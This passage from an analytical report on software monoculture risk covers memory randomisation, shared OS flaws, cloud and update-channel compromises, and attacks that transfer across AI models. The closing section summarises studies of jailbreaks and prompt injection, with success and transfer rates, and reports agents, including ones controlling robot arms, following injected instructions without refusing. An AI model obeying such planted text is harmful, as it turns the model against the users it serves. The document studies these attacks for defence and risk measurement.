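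Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to solve the problem, because their longer addresses would leave room for at least 40 random bits. At the pace of the 2004 test, guessing 40 bits would take more than a century on average. Nearly all desktops, servers and phones now have 64-bit processors, and the major operating systems randomise addresses by default, but they often use fewer than 40 bits. The Linux kernel's standard setting for 64-bit PCs randomises 28 bits of a shared library's address. Guessing those at the same pace would take about ten days of continuous crashes.

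A defender has a good chance of noticing ten days of crashes. In 2004 Shacham and colleagues doubted that monitoring would help. If a monitor shut the service down after a crash, anyone could take the service offline by crashing it. If the monitor allowed nine crashes a minute, it would delay the attacker by only two and a half days. With 28 bits of randomness, the same limit would delay the attacker by 28 years on average.

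Guessing has therefore become a poor method against most 64-bit programs, and attackers have more reason to look for a leak. An exploit may now need two flaws, one to reveal an address and one to take control, which makes it harder to build. Once built, however, it can work on every copy of the program despite the randomness, because it reads each machine's layout and adjusts to it.

Compilers can add further variation by shuffling the functions inside a library. Shacham and colleagues estimated that this adds 10 to 12 bits of randomness. It also prevents a leaked address from revealing where the other functions are. But any user or compromised program on the same machine can read the shuffled library, and recompiling the library to shuffle it again takes so long that few owners would do it often.

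No form of memory randomisation affects an attack that does not depend on memory addresses. Forrest and colleagues expected it to help little against mistakes in file permissions, misplaced trust between machines, or race conditions, in which two programs interfere with each other's use of a shared file. In a test, NCC Group's imitation of NotPetya took over most of a network using valid login details, and the result would have been much the same if every program's memory had been randomised.

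### Flaws that different operating systems share

Separately developed systems differ far more than randomised copies of one system do. To find out how much their flaws overlap, Garcia and colleagues took pairs of operating systems and counted the flaws that the database listed for both.

| Pair | Shared flaws, fat servers | As a share of the smaller total | Shared flaws, isolated thin servers |
|---|---|---|---|
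| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 282 | 84% | 40 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 265 | 54% | 85 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 37% | 33 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 66 | 31% | 13 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 4% | 6 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2003 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Red Hat and Windows Server 2008 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Systems with a common ancestor share many more flaws than unrelated systems do. Debian and Red Hat are both versions of Linux, but their makers had customised them enough that they shared only 13 flaws on isolated thin servers. On such servers, 130 flaws affected exactly two of the eleven systems, 43 affected three, and only 7 affected four or more.

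The most widespread flaw affected six systems. It was in the handling of TCP, the protocol that manages connections between computers, and it let attackers put a machine out of service but not take it over. Another flaw, in software that looks up Internet addresses, affected five systems, including Linux and Windows, and let attackers send users to false destinations. An organisation that ran different operating systems but used this lookup software on all of them would have been exposed on every one.

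These counts could be too high or too low. Garcia and colleagues assumed that one exploit works on every system that shares a flaw, but an attacker may need a separate exploit for each, so they may have overstated the overlap. They may also have missed some overlap, because the database can omit affected systems. For example, its entry for the address-lookup flaw links to notices from three BSD systems but does not list them as affected. Garcia and colleagues also discarded 293 entries that were unclear, disputed or duplicated. About 60% of those concerned Solaris and its open-source offshoot, so the low figures for these two are less certain than the rest.

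Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 vulnerability notes from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, gives a less favourable picture, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. He found that 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor, or about four new flaws a month. He counted vendors across all kinds of software, whereas Garcia and colleagues counted server operating systems. The two results are compatible if applications and common components share flaws more often than operating systems do. A comparison of four database products, which Garcia and colleagues also cite, found only a few bugs that affected more than one product and no case in which more than two failed together.

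Neither result shows that failures are independent. Even when separate teams write programs from scratch, the programs fail together more often than they would by chance. The operating-system figures also end in 2011.

### When a mixture of systems helps

A mixture can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many of its systems the attacker has to break. Take three different systems, and suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of holding a working exploit for each one, independently of the others. With p = 0.05, the chances are:

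| What the attacker needs | Calculation | Three different systems | Three identical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one system | 1 - (1-p)^3 | 14.3% | 5% |
| At least two | 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 | 0.7% | 5% |
| All three | p^3 | 0.0125% | 5% |

A thief who wants to get into a company's network has to break into only one system, so running three different systems instead of one almost triples the risk. Schneier makes this argument in his reassessment, where he treats a network as roughly as secure as its weakest component, and it is correct for that kind of attack. But an attacker who wants to deprive a city of emergency care has to disable all its hospitals. If the city has three hospitals and each runs a different system, the risk is one four-hundredth of what it would be if they all ran the same one.

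Some services are designed to keep working correctly even if an attacker breaks into one of their servers. Garcia and colleagues had in mind groups of servers that all process the same requests and agree on an answer. Such a group usually needs 3f+1 servers to tolerate f corrupted ones, so an attacker has to corrupt two servers to defeat a group of four. If each system has an independent 5% chance of being exploited, the attacker's chance of success is 1.4% when the four servers run different systems and 5% when they run the same one. With different systems, the attacker also needs two working exploits at the same time, and the vendor may patch the first flaw while the attacker is still looking for the second.

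*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a framework that uses automatic variation to force an attacker to break every copy of a program. It feeds the same input to several variants of the program and checks for differences in behaviour. For example, if two variants use address ranges that do not overlap, an exploit that contains a fixed address can work on at most one of them, and the other's different reaction exposes the attack. A leaked address defeats ASLR but not this protection, which does not rely on a secret. The drawback is that the defender has to run everything at least twice.

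All these figures depend on the systems failing independently. Suppose that a tenth of each system's 5% risk comes from a library that all three share. The chance of losing all three then rises from 0.0125% to about 0.5%, about 40 times higher, although no individual system is more vulnerable than before. For an organisation that needs at least one system to survive, finding such a shared library helps more than adding a fourth system.

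### The case for standardisation

Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer and long-standing critic of the monoculture argument, wrote on a mailing list in 2005 that as systems vary more, "system administration costs go off the chart", and gave the many versions of Linux as his example. Schneier's estimate was more moderate. He thought that running half Windows and half Linux would not double the cost, because some expertise overlaps, but that an organisation would still lose large economies of scale. His main concern was skill, since one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two configured by less expert staff.

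Suppose that, in the three-system example, spreading the staff over three systems doubles the risk to each, from 5% to 10%. The attacker's chance of breaking at least one rises to 27%, which is a strong reason for a single company to standardise. The chance of breaking all three is only 0.1%, still far below the 5% for one well-run system. A society that needs some of its systems to keep working therefore still benefits from diversity, even if each system is less well run.

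Companies decide for themselves whether to diversify their software. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, businesses were betting that diversification would cost more than it returned. CERIAS, Purdue University's security centre, accepted that a standard desktop for American government offices would make day-to-day maintenance easier, but thought it would probably be more vulnerable to zero-day exploits.

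Another objection is that there are too few alternatives. Bradner (2004) thought an organisation would struggle to find more than three operating systems for its personal computers. Schneier argues that two systems are little better than one, contrasting them with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow. But if an attacker has to break every system, adding a second independent one cuts the chance of success from 5% to 0.25%. Schneier's stronger point is that computers must share standards such as TCP/IP and PDF to communicate. Separate implementations of a standard help, but they cannot remove a flaw in the standard itself.

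Ranum also held that the monoculture is less uniform than it looks. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) lists some of his reasons, including that organisations patch at different rates and that some systems are only loosely connected to others. At a USENIX debate in 2004, one speaker, apparently Geer, replied that Ranum put too much faith in the diversity of Windows software, according to notes by the blogger cdevers (2004). The worm measurements partly support both men. Firewalls and patches protected many machines, but Slammer still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable ones, so the remaining differences between those machines saved very few of them.

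Uniformity also concentrates testing on a single version of the software. Forrest and colleagues granted that identical copies are simpler to debug, distribute and maintain, because a fault that one customer reports is present in every copy. Architecture & Governance's *Software Monocultures* adds that when hundreds of computers run the same software, one that behaves strangely is easy to spot. This works while an intruder is on a few machines, but an exploit that takes over all of them within minutes leaves no healthy majority for comparison.

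Securosis agreed with Ranum's conclusion mainly because all software has the same kinds of flaw. Small vendors write buffer overflows too, and their websites are open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form. Diversity would not have prevented break-ins that used these flaws. But attackers still need a separate exploit for each product, even when the kind of flaw is the same, and Securosis concedes that they would have to spend more time and effort on each system. The extra work does little to protect a single company, but it makes an attack on many organisations at once much harder to prepare.

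Securosis also credits Ranum with pointing out that the Internet had kept running through fifteen years of weekly break-ins. Securosis attributes this to companies being good at restoring their systems from backups. Because those break-ins were mostly spread out over time, they are weak evidence about an attack that forces thousands of organisations to restore at once, relying on the same few specialists.

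Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, proposed keeping the advantages of uniformity while varying the software automatically. They argued from the way attackers react to defences that a monoculture with this automated diversity is "a very sensible defense". Schneider and Lala (2009) likewise expected automatic variation to make it difficult for a single piece of malware to cause havoc. Administrators would still learn and configure only one product, which answers the objection about cost. Attackers blocked by randomisation will probably turn to weak settings and stolen passwords, and an organisation with a single platform can concentrate its experts on those.

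But automated diversity changes only the details that a compiler or operating system can vary without altering what the program does. A mistake in the program's logic, such as a login check that accepts an empty password, is therefore present in every variant. *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) describes the risk as manageable for most systems but a national security matter for the US government, whose agencies had largely settled on the same communication and collaboration software. Randomising the memory layout of every government computer would still leave those agencies dependent on one supplier and its update service.

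## Cloud platforms and update systems that reach many customers at once

A cloud platform has permission to create, copy and delete its customers' servers, and a software vendor can often install new code on its customers' computers. An attacker who takes over such a supplier gains the same permissions, and so does not need an exploit that works on the customers' own machines.

An exploit against copied software has to succeed on each machine separately, but an attacker who breaks into the operator of a shared service once can reach every customer the operator has authority over. Differences between the customers give little protection. A payroll service on Linux and a photo-sharing site on Windows may have no flaw in common, but if both rent machines from the same platform, an intruder with the platform's authority can copy the disks of both. The intruder also doesn't have to scan the Internet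 for victims, because the operator keeps a list of its customers.

| Part of the service | Normal job | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Creates machines and sets permissions | Copy disks, add administrators, delete backups |
| Identity system | Confirms who each user is | Log in as other people |
| Separation between customers | Keeps each customer to its own data | Reach other customers' data from an ordinary account |
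| Update channel | Delivers new code | Run code on machines that the customers own |

### The control plane

When a customer orders a new server, the request goes to the platform's control plane. The control plane checks the requester's identity and permissions, chooses a physical machine and starts the server there. The server then handles the customer's traffic largely by itself. An intruder who controlled the control plane could give the same orders as the customer, and the platform would carry them out as legitimate.

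Customers can limit the damage by keeping backups with another supplier and by encrypting stored data with keys the platform never receives. But a server normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and an intruder with enough privileges on the server could read it then.

No attacker is publicly known to have taken over the entire control plane of a major cloud platform. The closest cases involve the identity system, which determines whose commands the control plane carries out.

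### The stolen Microsoft signing key

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, a short digital document that identifies the user and carries a cryptographic signature. Other services check the signature instead of asking for the password again. The operator makes these signatures with a secret signing key, so anyone who obtains the key can forge tokens for any user it covers.

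In 2023 a group called Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key in this way. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a replacement caused a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

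Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, wrongly accepted tokens for business accounts that were signed with a consumer key. This happened because Microsoft had started to list its consumer and business keys at one address without adequately updating the code that applications used to tell them apart. With the key and this flaw, the group could open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

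The group opened mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. A less cautious intruder could have used the same key to open far more mailboxes, but this group was after intelligence, and each additional mailbox raised the risk of discovery.

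Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work, the company still did not know how the group had obtained the key and could not rule out that it had taken others.

### Separation between customers and the Entra ID flaw

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity service for organisations. Each organisation has its own tenant, a separate area that holds its users, groups and settings. All tenants run on the same service, so their separation depends on software that checks every request.

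In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that one of these checks was missing. Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services used undocumented tokens to act on behalf of users. An old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from his own test tenant, he could act as any user in another tenant, including a global administrator, who controls everything in it. An attacker could then have reached the organisation's mail, its files and the servers it rented from Microsoft. Stricter settings would not have protected the victim, because these tokens bypassed them.

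Mollema tested the individual steps only on his own tenants. Most tenants contain guest accounts from other organisations, which would have let an attacker move from one tenant to the next. He estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes what was needed to compromise most of the world's tenants, but he never tested this. The Stack, a technology news site, gave the flaw's severity as 9 out of 10, while the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), lists it as 10.

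Nobody is known to have taken anything through this flaw. Microsoft told Mollema that it had found no abuse in its internal records. Its customers cannot confirm this themselves, because an attacker could have read their directories without leaving a log entry. Changes to a directory usually did leave entries, which showed an odd combination of an administrator's login name and the display name of a Microsoft service, so a mass takeover would probably have left traces.

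### Update channels

A vendor usually signs each new release, and the customer's computer or an administrator can check the signature before installing the release. The signature shows that the release passed through the vendor's system, but not that the code is harmless, because if attackers insert code before the signing step, the vendor signs it along with the rest of the release.

In 2020 attackers used SolarWinds' software updates to distribute a malicious version of Orion, its product for monitoring corporate and government networks. About 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, according to a filing reported by Krebs on Security (2020). Fewer than 18,000 of those may have installed the malicious version. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through it.

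Some customers had downloaded the release but never installed it, and on other networks the malicious code could not contact the attackers. Most of the remaining customers escaped because the attackers chose to activate the malware on only a handful of networks, as The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* explains. The White House official in charge of the response gave a slightly different count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to HSToday's *Neuberger*. Both totals are well under 1% of the customers who had received the bad release. Many of the companies were technology firms, which have customers of their own.

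LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to many different AI models, suffered two such compromises in 2026. It is an attractive target because it handles its users' access keys for several AI providers. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the March attack appears to have grown out of an earlier one, in which a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. The scanner stole credentials, which the group apparently used to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. NHS England reported in an alert that the versions were uploaded at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38.

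In those three hours, the malware collected cloud logins and other secrets from the machines that installed it. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). The archive shows that thieves held some of each company's credentials, but not that anyone had used them.

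LiteLLM then strengthened its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it signed its software images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. In October, it temporarily extended publishing rights so that two engineers could release bug fixes every day. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) relays the project's explanation of the attack that followed. In May, someone had accidentally put a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to reach an internal system and extract the organisation owner's access token, which gave access to all the organisation's code. On 21 October, the attacker triggered a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The build system fetched code from a repository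 whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen, and signed the result.

The October release was on PyPI for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. A single company may account for many of those downloads, because its automated tests can fetch the same package many times a day. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at about 23 million downloads a week. If those are spread evenly, roughly 230,000 would fall in the same length of time, so only about a fifth of the usual downloads were of the bad release. The rest were probably requests for a specific older version, as careful developers make. Business customers who used LiteLLM's separate private registry were also unaffected.

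| | SolarWinds, 2020 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the bad release | Up to 18,000 customers | Number unknown | About 49,000 downloads |
| Organisations whose credentials were exposed | Number unknown | About 2,500 | Number unknown |
| Organisations known to have been exploited | Fewer than 100 by the company's count | Number unknown | Number unknown, but the attacker tested stolen cloud logins within five hours |

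The low share in the SolarWinds case may not apply to other attacks. The SolarWinds attackers chose their victims and worked through networks one after another, so their time limited how many they could handle. The LiteLLM malware, by contrast, automatically collected secrets from every machine it ran on. The number of victims then depended on how quickly the thieves could use the stolen credentials and how quickly the owners replaced them.

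### What two outages show about dependence

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. The file made the software read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

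The machines affected by CrowdStrike's update made up less than 1% of all Windows computers. But CrowdStrike sold mainly to large organisations, many of which used its software on the computers that ran check-in desks and patient records, so a count of machines is a poor measure of how much a society depends on a supplier. The update channel reached all the affected machines in little more than an hour, without the scanning that a worm needs to find its targets.

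The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025 began in one region, Northern Virginia. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left an empty address record for DynamoDB, a database service, so other programs could no longer find it. Those programs included parts of Amazon's own control plane, such as the system that starts new servers. Amazon restored the address within three hours, but full recovery took most of the day. Snapchat, Signal and several British banks had trouble, and customers in other regions could not reliably change their users' permissions, because that function depended on Virginia.

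The two outages give a rough idea of the harm someone with the operator's authority could cause by deliberately switching systems off. Neither shows that an attacker could have taken control. An empty address record gives nobody access to a database, and an attacker would have to get past CrowdStrike's own controls to send a malicious file through its channel. The likelihood of such an attack depends on the operator's security, which these accidents didn't test.

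Accidents are also easier to catch than attacks. If a vendor sends each update to 1% of its customers first, it can spot a file that crashes computers before the other 99% receive it. Malicious code can stay inactive until the trial is over. The SolarWinds malware stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a short trial on a few machines would have shown no problems.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

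There are good figures on supplier concentration in British finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports on the use of AI at 118 firms. Each firm could list its top three outside suppliers of cloud services, models and data.

| Type of supplier | Share of mentions for the top three, 2024 | Share in 2022 |
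|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms | 73% | Somewhat higher |
| AI models | 44% | 18% |
| Data | 33% | 25% |

These are shares of all the supplier mentions in firms' answers, not of spending or of firms. Each firm could name one to three suppliers, so the top three cloud platforms' combined share of 73% means that each was named, on average, by between 24% and 73% of the firms that answered the question. For models the range is 15% to 44%. The survey also doesn't show how much harm a failure would cause, and firms rated 62% of their AI uses as being of low importance. The rise in the top three model suppliers' share from 18% to 44% is still striking, because the share of AI uses that came from outside suppliers grew from 17% to a third over the same two years. A hosted AI model carries the risks of a shared service in addition to any possible attacks on the model itself.

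In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) argues that advanced AI models greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws. Because banks rely on the same software, cloud services and payment networks, attackers become more likely to find and use weaknesses in many of them at once. The IMF says the resulting failures could interrupt payments and force institutions to sell assets in a hurry. It notes that the most capable AI systems were not yet widely available and that closed financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, but it expects both protections to erode quickly. The mechanism is plausible, but the IMF does not estimate its probability.

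*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a staff note published the following month, treats shared technology and shared suppliers as separate risks. Banks that run the same database on their own servers share any flaw in it, but each can patch or disconnect its own copy, whereas banks that rent the database from one provider have to wait for that provider to act. The note adds that supervisors have few standard measures of such dependence, so banks and authorities may not know where it is greatest.

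### What the operator can do for everyone

A bank that waits for its cloud provider to fix a flaw may still be safe sooner than one that patches its own servers. Mollema reported the Entra ID flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Customers had nothing to install, so none stayed vulnerable by patching late.

The operator can also shut an attacker out everywhere at once. By 27 June 2023, eleven days after the State Department reported the intrusion, Microsoft had invalidated the stolen signing key and the credentials derived from it. Storm-0558 switched almost immediately to phishing, which suggests the measure worked.

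Operators can also watch for attacks across all their customers, although in that case a customer, the State Department, noticed first. It had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Customers without that licence had little chance of seeing the same signs. The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Moving to a shared service replaces the varied skills of many administrators with those of a single operator, so customers benefit only if that operator is good at security.

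Repair is much harder once the damage has reached machines or secrets the operator doesn't control. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM packages within hours in March, but each affected organisation had to replace its own stolen keys. *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua, reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some of those keys still working almost five months later.

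Operators also hesitate to use their power because a mistake affects every customer. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys after a replacement caused an outage, so the 2016 key was still in service when Storm-0558 used it. An intruder can also use the operator's authority to obstruct the investigation. In October the LiteLLM attacker used a third engineer's account to delete the records of the release.

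Regulators have begun to treat large suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system. The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) says that the European Central Bank and the Bank of England now explicitly include cloud and AI vendors in their resilience rules. It recommends mapping institutions' dependence on these vendors across the system and planning for outages that hit many institutions at once. Adrian and colleagues put more weight on limiting how far a single breach can spread (its "blast radius").

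One way to do that is to divide customers into groups with separate signing keys. With ten equal groups, a thief with one key could forge tokens for a tenth of the customers, provided every service checked which key belonged to which group. Microsoft already uses separate keys for its national clouds, which serve certain governments and countries, and Mollema thought his attack probably could not have crossed into them from the public cloud. But he thought it would probably have worked between tenants inside the same national cloud, because separate keys do not remove a flaw from code that every group runs.

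## Attacks that work on many AI models

A hosted AI model is a shared service that an attacker can sometimes exploit just by giving it the right text, without breaking into its operator. If an attack made for one model also works on another, which is called transfer, the attacker can reach the other model's users too.

### What the models have in common

| What the products share | Example | What an attacker gains |
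|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | A legal research tool and a shop's chatbot call the same provider | An attack found through one product may work on the other |
| Copies of the same weights | Two hospitals run the same downloaded model | Unlimited private testing on an identical copy |
| Training data or a teacher | Two firms train different models on a third model's answers | An attack made for one model has a better chance against the other |

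Products that call the same hosted model share nearly all its weaknesses, though they differ in the instructions their developers give the model, the tools it can use and the filters around it. An attacker can find an exploit through one product and then try it on the others. But every attempt runs on the provider's servers, where staff may notice it, and the provider can then change the model for all its customers.

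Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so an attacker can test on a private copy where nobody else sees the attempts. Access to the weights also allows extra search methods, though these are not always the best ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two methods against a small Qwen model. The method that used the weights succeeded in 24.1% of cases, while the one that used only the model's answers succeeded in 45.2%.

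Many companies fine-tune an open model, which means they train it further on their own data, and keep the result private. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the original model's weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse, on several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked best on fine-tuned versions of the model they were made for, so an attacker can prepare an attack on a private model without ever using it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found much the same for image recognition, where attacks made with only the public model's weights worked almost as well as those made with full access to the target.

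A developer can design fine-tuning to prevent some attacks from transferring between the original model and the adapted one. *Snare* (2026) tested a small defensive add-on to a model's weights, and one common type of jailbreak then almost never transferred in either direction.

Models from different developers can share weaknesses too. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak inputs on 20 open models from three families. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly to each prompt inside its network, and checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models, though they also transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs.

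Angell and colleagues then used distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, to make models more alike. They trained the student on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts, mixed with some of the student's own refusals. Afterwards, jailbreaks made for the student worked better on the teacher. Distillation can therefore make two models' weaknesses more similar even if the teacher's answers contain nothing harmful.

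### What prompt injection can do

Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a program. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, this kind of injection is an outsider's attack on the user. Hofer and colleagues explain that it works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document as one continuous text, separated only by markers. The model may therefore follow an instruction in the document as if the user had given it.

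The harm from an injection depends on what the model can do besides write. An injection can make a model that only summarises leave out a warning or praise a bad research paper. It might make an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, delete emails or add a hidden way into a program. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint told Infosecurity Magazine that the impact "scales with AI privilege" and that a browser AI that can only summarise is low-risk (*Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*).

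Suppose 1,000 companies use the same email assistant and all receive the same malicious message. If the assistant follows the message's instructions 20% of the time, but only 10% of the companies let it make payments without a person's approval, the attacker can expect payments from about 20 companies. Differences in permissions therefore provide some of the diversity that the shared model lacks, as long as the companies don't all keep the same default settings.

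*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested three models of the GPT-6 generation that controlled robot arms. One model was tested at three levels of reasoning effort, which made five settings in total. Instructions injected into emails, vendor updates and driver outputs succeeded 82% to 91% of the time in each setting. No model refused or asked for confirmation in the recorded episodes. The similar rates suggest a common weakness, but they don't establish that the same injections worked in every setting.

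### How well injections transfer between agents

Researchers measure transfer by collecting attacks that worked on one agent and trying them on others. The largest collections come from public competitions in which people attack commercial models that use simulated tools.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest run by the company Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the organisers tried the attacks on other models, they found similar weaknesses in models from the same provider and warned of "correlated failures across different AI systems".

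*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that collected 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

| Model the attack first broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
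|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the best-defended model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. An attacker who wants to reach many models should therefore develop attacks against the best-defended one. Hofer and colleagues also found that injections developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. With direct access to GPT-5, their better method succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and at least one of four attempts worked in 30% of cases.

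The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from only 44 attacks. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the measured transfer between models. They also saw the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as upper bounds for single-message attacks.

One participant used a single template to submit 63 nearly identical attacks, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The template resembles a software exploit that needs only small changes for each target, but it is less dependable because a model can respond differently to the same text. Many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model they had originally broken, though on the best-defended models repeated attacks worked at least 50% of the time. At a 50% success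 rate, an attacker who can send three messages has an 87.5% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent.

Attacks transferred much less consistently in tests on coding agents. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reused injections made for one model on agents that ran other models. By one measure, the success rate reached 97.92% on GPT-5.5 for attacks involving the software package Pandas, but fell below 25% on several models for attacks involving Numpy. The larger models were often easier to attack, perhaps because they follow instructions more faithfully.

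*NameTrap* (2026) tested code that steers an agent towards writing insecure programs. The attack failed every time in 21 of 40 combinations of source and target model. Code made for one Qwen model worked 32% of the time on that model, 50% on a DeepSeek model and never on GPT-5.4-mini. The number of agents that use a given kind of model is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a particular attack will reach.

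Two agents can also share a flaw in the software that manages a model's tools and passes it messages. *LivePI* (2026) found that injections in group chats succeeded on every model it tested, and attributes this at least partly to how the agent software handled chats. Injections in emails succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time. A company that replaced the model but kept the agent software might have kept the chat flaw too.

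Individual attacks become less effective as developers train new models to resist them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that by autumn 2026 the attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But they found that a more capable AI attacker that adapted its injections to the target still succeeded, including against Gemini models that had seemed robust. Models became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

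The models may resist attacks better in real use than they did in this test. The researchers switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini. The injected action was also unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful, so there were fewer signs of an attack for a model to detect. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, which anyone can copy and run, resisted particularly poorly.

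### Counting the attacks that break a whole group

The number of attacks an adversary needs to break several models depends on how much the successful attacks overlap, which success rates for individual models do not measure. *INFUSE* (2026) used one set of injection tests on several model families and found an average success rate of 19.6%, with a range from 8.4% to 41.9%. If two models are each vulnerable to 20% of attacks, any attack that breaks one also breaks the other when those are the same 20%, but the adversary needs at least two attacks when the two sets do not overlap.

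*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a measure called Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). SAR is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. A low value means a few inputs are enough. If no set of inputs breaks the chosen share, SAR is 1.

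Take six models, A to F, and three inputs:

| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

Inputs 2 and 3 together break all six models, and no single input does, so SAR for the whole group is 2/6, or 0.33. Input 1 alone is enough to break half the models, which gives an SAR of 1/6, or 0.17. If each model instead required a different input, the attacker would need six inputs and SAR for the whole group would be 1. Testing one model at a time would miss this difference, because an attacker could break every individual model in both cases.

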